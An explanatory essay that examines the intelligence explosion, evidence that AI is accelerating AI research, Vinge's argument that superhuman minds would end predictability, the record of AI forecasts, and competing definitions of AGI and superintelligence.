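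One reason is that ideas get harder to find. By 2014, keeping Moore's law on schedule took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because ideas got harder to find much more slowly than chips improved. Research effort doubled a little over four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, which gives an r of about 5. The figure does not carry over to AI software, but it shows that diminishing returns, which the equation already includes through b, are compatible with an explosion.

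Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting. Whether gains count as linear can depend on the units. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in points, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Measuring software by its computing efficiency avoids the choice of units but does not fully answer the objection. The discontinuity in human history is supposed to come from better minds, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency may not produce a mind that anyone would call a thousand times better.

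His point about physical limits is correct, and the supporters' models allow for it. The supporters disagree with him about how far off those limits are, which matters because limits far above human ability would not prevent superintelligence.

Supporters find bottlenecks the hardest objection to answer. If AI made nine-tenths of research instantaneous and the other tenth took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster, however intelligent the AI became. In AI research, running experiments is the obvious candidate for the slow part.

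### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its products. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, most might be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

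How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between thinking and experimenting. Extra researchers soon add almost nothing if the two are poor substitutes, while careful reasoning can replace most experiments if they are good ones. In a common middle case, where both count equally, ten times the research labour on the same chips gives about 3.2 times the progress, the square root of ten. This case also changes how to read the estimates of r, because researchers and chips grew together in the past. With chips fixed and labour counting for half, a historical r of 1 becomes 0.5, and only a historical r above 2 would produce an explosion.

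Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate from AI companies' spending how well thinking and experiments can substitute for each other. Their results were inconclusive. Thinking and experiments looked like good substitutes under one set of assumptions, but poor ones if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more and more of them. This argument holds if researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they can learn it only from models close to the largest in existence, the saved compute goes into making each experiment bigger instead of running more experiments.

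Better judgment about which experiments to run would also save chip time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this judgment in AI models with eight open-ended research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and protecting models against hostile prompts. The model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran them on a single Nvidia chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline. A score of 2 means that a model needed half the baseline's chip time to reach the same result.

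Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 2.3, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' score doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and every three months from then on, while the quality of their final results doubled about every 15 months throughout.

The tasks were easier than real research because each came with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring in four of them, an earlier model's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also searched 540 of the models' submissions for a component that was not already in the literature, and found none. The human experts did not invent anything either, so the lack of new components may be due more to the limit of 40 hours of chip time than to the limits of AI.

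When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into a published forecasting model, the probability that improving research judgment alone would be enough for an explosion rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that judgment about which problems are worth solving, which they did not test, improves just as fast.

### Three claims about AI doing AI research

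Reports of self-improving AI often combine three claims: that AI helps with AI research, that it does most of that research, and that its contribution is making AI progress accelerate. AI could help without doing most of the research. Even if it did most of the research, progress might not accelerate, because new ideas could become harder to find fast enough to offset AI's contribution.

**AI helps.** The best evidence of this would come from a trial that randomly gave AI to some research teams and not to others. People's own impressions are a poor substitute. In a randomized trial in early 2025, with much weaker models, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower.

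Records of finished work are more reliable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. An agent that completes several hours of a researcher's work nearly half the time is clearly useful, even if someone has to check its output. It would be surprising if a trial in late 2026 still found that AI slowed researchers down.

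**AI does most of the research.** A company could test this by removing the human researchers and measuring how much progress remained. Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar standard, under which AI must be able to make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, unaided and at the same cost. OpenAI's percentages count only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and somebody had to decide that those tasks were worth doing, so they don't show whether AI does most of the research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that OpenAI itself says people are still central to AI development.

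Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part of AI research to hand over to AI. In TASTE, a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, the task is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with the expert answers an estimated 77 percent of the time over 92 pairs. The best model agreed 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. So the evidence does not show that AI does most of AI research, if choosing the problems counts as part of it.

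**Progress is accelerating because of AI.** To establish this, one would have to observe progress speeding up while the numbers of researchers and chips grow no faster than before, and slowing again when researchers stop using AI. No company has published the second observation. The closest thing to the first is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding period, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent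 of the current acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to help to double the overall pace of progress. Some progress comes from training on more chips every year, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments count equally, that takes four to nine times the labour, or perhaps ten times allowing for the easy ideas running out. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is close, but both numbers are rough. When METR included other companies' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, which by the same arithmetic would take only about three times the labour.

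There are two more reasons for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. The pace has also nearly doubled before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Even so, people with access to the data think AI is the main cause this time, which is the best evidence so far that the loop has started to matter.

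It is not yet evidence of an explosion. If r is below 1, automating research gives progress one large boost, and then the pace declines. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but one year is a short time to see them. Suppose that AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips and that software efficiency was tripling every six months. A year later, the pace would be 28 percent higher if r were 1.2 and 18 percent lower if r were 0.8. METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish these two cases.

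## The singularity as a point beyond which prediction fails

For Vinge, the singularity is the point after which people can no longer see even roughly where events are going. He called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and thought the arrival of minds greater than ours would bring it about. Forecasts of growth and self-improvement, by contrast, assume that people can still roughly predict events.

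### Vinge's argument

Vinge ran into this problem when writing fiction. In a note in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, quoted in LessWrong's *Vinge law*, he recalled sending the editor John Campbell a story about a superhuman mind. Campbell's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A writer can say that a character is a genius, but to show the genius's ideas, the writer has to think of them too. Yudkowsky later turned this into a rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can still solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, but this only makes the character faster than the author, not smarter.

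The 1993 essay applies the same reasoning to the future. Science-fiction writers, Vinge reported, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set the unknowable millions of years ahead, and now even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to a time after superhuman minds. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. To predict exactly what a mind will do, a forecaster has to work out whatever that mind works out.
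2. Nobody can do this for a mind much greater than their own.
3. Once such minds exist, they will drive events.
4. So nobody will be able to predict events.

These steps apply whether the greater mind comes from AI or from one of Vinge's other three routes, but the kind of mind that results does matter. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand dog-years, would arrive at a single human insight. The argument is much more persuasive for the strong kind, because a forecaster has some idea of what a very fast human would want.

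The thirty years that Vinge allowed for the technology ended in 2023, and he would have been surprised if the singularity came after 2030. He was less certain than those dates suggest. In a 1998 debate on the Extropians email list, he ranked the possible outcomes and put second the one in which no singularity happens, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

### Unpredictable to whom, and about what?

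Step 4 claims much more than the first three steps support. Whether an event can be predicted depends on who is forecasting, what the question is, and how far ahead the event is. Astronomers can predict the solar eclipse of September 2090, and superintelligence would not change that unless it altered the Moon's orbit. Even without superintelligence, nobody can reliably predict tomorrow's share prices.

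One can therefore define a horizon for each question as the distance in time at which the best available forecasts become no better than an uninformed guess. This horizon is thousands of years for eclipses and about two weeks for the weather. Vinge's singularity would be a period in which the horizons for most questions about human affairs shrank to almost nothing. They would probably shrink at different times, so there might be no single point to call the singularity.

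Hal Finney, a programmer, made a related objection in the 1998 debate. He concluded that humans might foresee simple things about greater minds without following their thoughts, even if, as people often say, humans will understand those minds no better than insects understand humans. His examples were butterflies, which predict human behaviour well enough for their purposes by treating a person as a large animal to avoid, and lice and cockroaches, which thrive by living with people. However, these insects are all survivors, and even cockroaches did not foresee human threats such as insecticide.

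Vinge's summary in that debate was milder than his essay. He wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", which is a matter of degree. Hanson complained that the concept now seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

Whether prediction fails also depends on who is predicting, and people can use machines to help. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically level in July 2026 with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. That comparison relies on human forecasts last collected in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI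 systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. If a superhuman mind appeared, people might have nearly as capable machines to help predict it, though they would have to trust those machines.

### Predicting the outcome without the steps

Even without such help, a forecaster can sometimes predict how things will end. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same next move for both in any position, but he still expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in a strange city can't predict each turn but can be confident of getting there.

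Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show that the forecaster in such cases may still be able to predict the outcome. Suppose that before every move by Deep Blue, the chess computer, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your expectations about each move are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a fair chance against RandomBlue.

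Surprising moves by the two players also have opposite implications. Deep Blue chooses the move it has calculated to be best, so when it plays one you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and your chances have fallen, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Because you know that Deep Blue chooses moves to win, you can predict more about how the game will end than you could from your probabilities for each move alone.

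This breaks the argument between steps 2 and 4, but only if the forecaster knows the goal. Yudkowsky accepts this condition, saying he can predict the result because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do. In the airport example, you have to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. If the friend secretly wanted to kidnap you, skilful driving would make your forecast less accurate. A defender of Vinge can reply that a superhuman mind's goals might be unknown, or too strange for people to describe.

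Arbital's partial answer is that someone who found a huge alien machine could recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to move electrical energy without knowing what the energy was for. Most goals require energy, materials and protection from interference, so a forecaster might expect a capable system to seek these whatever its other goals. That would be useful to know, but it leaves out most of what people would want to know, such as whether the system would use the energy to run hospitals or weapons factories.

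Knowing the goals may not be enough either. If two equally strong systems have incompatible goals, a forecaster who knows both still cannot say which system will prevail.

### How one would tell

If how far ahead people can predict were shrinking, carefully recorded forecasts would become less accurate. A single bad long-range forecast of AI does not show that this is happening, because such forecasts have always been poor. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, noted that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. In their 2012–13 survey, the median respondent gave even odds that a machine able to do most human professions would exist by 2040. In spring 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put AGI, under a much stricter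 definition, at 2050, 24 years away.

To tell whether prediction is getting worse, one would need to compare forecasts made the same distance ahead in different years. But accelerating growth would increase the errors even if people understood events as well as before. Suppose forecasters always misjudge the number of doublings by a tenth. If a quantity doubles twice a year, their forecast for a year ahead is wrong by about 15 percent. If it doubles eight times a year, the forecast is wrong by about 74 percent. One could allow for this by measuring the distance ahead in doublings instead of months.

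The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. The average squared error of a set of forecasts is the sum of two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error, and variance measures how far individual errors scatter around that average. Suppose five milestones arrive 10, 12, 14, 11 and 13 months earlier than forecast. The typical error is 12 months, but nearly all of it is bias, so moving every forecast 12 months earlier would leave errors of at most two months. Now suppose the errors are 13 months late, 16 early, 11 late, 12 early and 4 late. The typical error is again about 12 months, but the average is zero, so moving every forecast by the same amount would not help. Forecast errors beyond a prediction horizon should look like the second case.

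### The record of AI forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on a 2022 contest among 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of the contest's 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to results AI systems later achieved.

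| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected less than happened, and the superforecasters were further off. But both were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. These forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60 without any singularity in carbon capture, so a large forecasting error is not enough to show that a singularity has occurred.

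The institute also compared participants with a rule that continued the current trend. Neither individual forecasters nor the group median beat it. The rule had an advantage because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, or rare events that didn't happen. But where continuing the trend works as well as the forecasters' predictions, the future has not become unpredictable.

Forecasts for a single year have been much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the results at the end of 2025. Most of these people were early in their careers and expected fast progress.

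| Question | Start of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
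| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The error in the revenue forecast shows how to check whether a prediction failed for ordinary reasons. The survey gave respondents a starting figure that was months out of date, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure. The outdated figure therefore explains only part of the error, and the rest arose because revenue grew 4.8 times in a year, more than these respondents expected.

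Panels that include more senior experts have done worse. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* expected the best score on a test of very hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. A model reached 33 percent just after the survey closed. This is limited evidence, because the test had only 15 problems and the model solved 5.

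The institute's panel had similar trouble the following spring forecasting METR's "time horizon", which here means the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

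### Bias or horizon?

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere fail. The most dramatic failure was in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems chosen in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Alexander reports that even that summer, the top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 5 percent.

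This is the best evidence for a horizon, since the forecast failed only months ahead and the AI forecasters failed too. But one event that was given a 5 percent chance is weak evidence, because such events should happen one time in twenty. Like most of the other surprises, it also came early, and errors that run in one direction are a reason to shift the next forecast earlier. There are also fewer independent errors than there seem to be, because a single unexpected speed-up can make the forecasts on twenty benchmarks wrong at once.

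Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to think of progress in proportional terms, where a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94 percent by September 2026. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts improved.

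Other forecasters have corrected themselves too. In contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress at first. By the second year the researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still expected progress to be too slow, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If progress had already passed the point where prediction fails, the researchers should not have been able to learn from their mistakes.

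Some people also overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI that takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within three years. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they raised the figure to about 75 percent in July 2026. Actual progress therefore fell between earlier published forecasts.

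Forecasts of AI may still become less reliable for a reason unrelated to superhuman minds. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a scenario for 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario was largely right about the technology, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents. It was mostly wrong about politics and culture, predicting, for example, that the internet would split into separate ideological networks. Nardo expects politics to matter more to AI from now on. If so, forecasts about AI will get worse on average because more of them will be about politics, which was already hard to predict before computers existed.

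Forecasting contests can measure errors only on questions that somebody thought to ask, so they can miss the problem Vinge described as a writer, that he could not imagine what a greater mind would do. The researchers had solving a Millennium problem on their list, but with the wrong date. A series of important developments that nobody had listed would be stronger evidence for his view.

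## Superintelligence as outperforming people

Vinge's argument depends on minds much greater than human ones. The most common account of "greater" is the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book, which Erler and Müller (2025) quote in *AI as IA*. It defines superintelligence by performance alone, as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest".

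The words "virtually all domains" rule out specialized systems. A chess program that no person can beat has only what Bostrom called domain-specific superintelligence. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls such systems "savants" and includes pocket calculators among them. In the 1998 paper, Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community, although they can do things no single person can. He argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

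### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes the definitions of three forms of superintelligence from Bostrom's book. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform "any current cognitive system". A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

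Suppose a panel of examiners can communicate with a possible superintelligence only through written messages. Speed would be the easiest quality to notice, for example if the system took an hour to write reports that take a good analyst a month. It would be harder to tell whether the author was one fast mind or a few hundred ordinary ones working in parallel. To find out, the examiners could set a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before, so that extra workers cannot help. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner.

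It is less clear that speed alone is intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether the faster of two programs that behave identically is the more intelligent. The faster one does better under a deadline, but they are equal without one, so the answer depends on the time limit. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, finds that OpenAI's Astra model does only things he could do himself, but faster. Such a system could still be a speed superintelligence if it was fast enough and could do everything people can. Goertzel's other complaint, that Astra lacks a creative spark, is more serious because it concerns something the system cannot do at any speed.

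Companies are the closest existing thing to a collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, but Bostrom reserved the term for much more powerful systems. Companies are also slow. In Grace's example, an employee at a Target store can stop someone stealing chewing gum as quickly as any individual could, but the company may have spent months working out the procedures that put them there. A collective of AI copies might not have this weakness, since copies could share memories directly. The examiners might then be unable to tell it from a single mind.

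Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to recognise. Bostrom explained it by comparing humans with other animals. The examiners would have to see the system succeed at something people cannot do, however many of them try and however long they take. Strictly speaking, there may be no such task, because a person with enough paper could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, even if it took billions of years. In practice, success at a task that had defeated every human group for decades would be good evidence. The examiners must also be able to recognise success, which they can do when an answer is easier to check than to find, as with a mathematical proof or the design of an engine. If the system advised them on a new constitution, they might wrongly judge excellent advice to be mistaken.

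Bostrom thought that each form could eventually produce the others. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further and argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, because an AGI could achieve all three forms. This doesn't follow. An AGI with enough chips might be able to run faster, copy itself and improve itself, but it isn't a superintelligence until it has done so.

### The levels of AGI

Bostrom's definition gives a single threshold. *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, instead proposes a scale that rates a system's performance against people and separately records whether the system is narrow or general. To be rated as general at a given level, a system must perform at that level on most tasks in a wide range that includes learning new skills.

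| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, image generators | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
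| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

From level 2 up, a system is compared with adults who have the skill in question. A system that writes English, for instance, is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. The paper seems to apply this rule inconsistently. It places the image generator DALL-E 2 at Expert level because its pictures are better than "most people are able to draw", but most people are not skilled at drawing.

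Unlike Bostrom's definition, Level 5 does not require a system to outperform people by a wide margin. A system that beat the best person at every task by 1 percent would be an ASI for Morris and colleagues, but not a superintelligence for Bostrom. Their ASI would still have to beat a different champion at almost every task, which no human has ever come close to doing.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale with six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. An AI "expert" leads the work while a person guides it, and an "agent" is fully autonomous. They keep this scale separate because greater capability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't require anyone to grant it. A hospital could use the same model to answer doctors' questions or to run a ward. Under this scheme, a superintelligent system would still count as one if it only answered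 questions or if the law barred it from every job, because the test is what a system can do.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the scheme's choice between "narrow" and "general" is too crude. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades generality in levels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. Those decisions remain tied to DeepMind, which also builds systems that people would want to rate.

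Morris and colleagues did not list any tasks either. DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a list of human cognitive abilities to test, but acknowledges that existing tests do not cover all of them and lack robust comparisons with people.

### Beating an organisation

DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026 and since revised, sets a much higher bar for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues define an AGI as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Competent AGI, but that level uses the median skilled adult, who is much harder to beat because the median adult cannot do some tasks at all, such as translating Portuguese.

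An ASI, by contrast, must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010, and it must do so in virtually every field. It must also finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If there were 20,000 experts, it would have to do better in one year than they could with 200,000 years of combined work.

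The AI is compared with an organisation partly for fairness, since one AI system may consist of millions of copies running at once. How much harder this makes the test depends on the task. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet. Genewein and colleagues allow the human side to use its best individual if that works better than a group, so in chess the organisation is little stronger than the champion. An organisation designing an airliner, however, is far more capable than any individual.

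The paper fixes the experts' technology at 2010 because people's abilities grow with their tools. Suppose a system outperforms every laboratory in 2027, and by 2030 the laboratories have better software and overtake it. With a moving baseline, the system would stop counting as a superintelligence without having changed. At the extreme, people could always match a superintelligence by building one and using it to do the task. The paper assumes that experts with 2010 technology and ten years to work could not do that. This is reasonable, since ten years after 2010 the entire AI industry had reached GPT-3, which could not do simple arithmetic reliably.

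But comparing a system with people from a fixed year can overstate its advantage over people today. AlphaFold can predict in minutes a protein structure that biologists in 2010 would have needed long laboratory work to determine. Compared with those biologists, a new system that only matched AlphaFold would look superhuman at this task, even though anyone can now use AlphaFold. For judging whether people today could keep up with a system or defend themselves against it, the relevant baseline is people with today's tools. Morris and colleagues similarly would compare self-driving cars with drivers who have modern safety aids, but they leave open the general question of which tools to allow.

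Genewein and colleagues also consider a rival definition, on which a system is superintelligent when a large group of people working with it do no better than the system alone. This removes the need to choose a year, because the people can use any tools, including the system itself. It can also be a much stricter test. In chess, for years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a good player working with a program could still beat the program alone.

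They set this definition aside for two reasons. It might be much harder to meet, if people working with AI can keep adding something long after the AI outperforms every unaided organisation. It also wrongly suggests that people would be obsolete once a system met it. Even if nobody could improve on the system's reasoning, people would still have to use the system for its output to be useful and worthwhile to them.

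### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a system is tested on 100 tasks and beats the median adult on 95 of them, the world's best specialist on 40, and a large organisation on 5.

| Definition | Opponent | Tasks won | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | Median person | 95 | Met |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Median skilled adult | Between 40 and 95 | Unknown |
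| ASI (Morris and colleagues) | Every person | 40 | Not met |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of experts | About 5 | Not met |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 2014) | "Humans" | 95 or 40 | Depends on which humans |

Two people could agree on all these results and still disagree about whether the system is superintelligent. Someone who takes Bostrom's "humans" to mean typical humans could say yes, if the system won its 95 tasks by a wide margin. But the system loses to the best specialist on 60 tasks, so someone who takes the word to mean the "best human brains" of his 1998 definition would say no.

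The score also depends on how the tasks are listed. If the examiners split each of the five tasks that the system loses to the median adult into ten smaller ones, and it loses all of those, it wins only 95 out of 145, or 66 percent, although its abilities haven't changed.

### Uneven ability

A system like this one, far above people at some tasks and below them at others, is called "jagged". Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average, and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

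z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The method limits z to between -3 and 3 so that one extreme result cannot dominate the jaggedness index, which is the standard deviation of the z values across tasks. An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task. The example used to illustrate the method covers two Google models and only two tests.

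| Model | z in competition maths | z in visual puzzles | Average z | Jaggedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better, and it is also less jagged because it improved most where the older model was weakest. The choice of people also affects this measure. The maths baseline comes from entrants to a selective competition, while the puzzle baseline comes from people closer to the general public. If the models were compared with all adults, both would probably reach the cap in maths, and Gemini 3 Pro's jaggedness would rise from 0.91 to about 1.3.

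The cap also means the index can't identify a superintelligence. If human scores follow a bell curve, a model at the cap, a z of 3, does as well as the best person in about 740. A system at that level in every task would have an average of 3 and a jaggedness of 0, and so would a system a thousand times better.

Because AI systems' abilities are uneven, it is misleading to think of AGI as a machine that resembles a person. Morris and colleagues treat a system's level of AGI as a minimum, set by its general ability rather than its strongest skills. By the time a system's general ability reaches the human median, its strongest skills may be far above it, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. A system could also transform parts of the economy before its general ability reached the median, if its strengths were the ones an industry needed.

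*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the abilities of several AI systems and finds that language and social cognition are among the strongest. Planning actions and object permanence are among the weakest, even though human babies acquire object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight.

Strengths can also hide weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls this "capability contortions" and argues that it creates a brittle illusion of generality. For instance, a model that cannot form lasting memories might reread all its notes before every reply. Under the 2023 levels, which measure what a system can do and ignore how it does it, this is not a weakness as long as it works. The objection matters when the workaround fails on longer or less familiar tasks, so a fair test has to include some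 of those.

A superintelligence might not be jagged, because a sufficiently advanced system could find its own weak points and train them away. Morris and colleagues mention this possibility but expect jaggedness to last. If they are right, the first system that anyone calls superintelligent will probably have some embarrassing failures. Whether these disqualify it depends on how many exceptions the definition allows.

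### What "virtually all" permits

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* illustrates Bostrom's definition with an imaginary system that beats people in 17 of 20 domains. That is 85 percent, a loose reading of the definition's "virtually all". Morris and colleagues decline to set a percentage for their own levels. They expect it to be very high but below 100, because people count as generally intelligent without being consistently good at everything.

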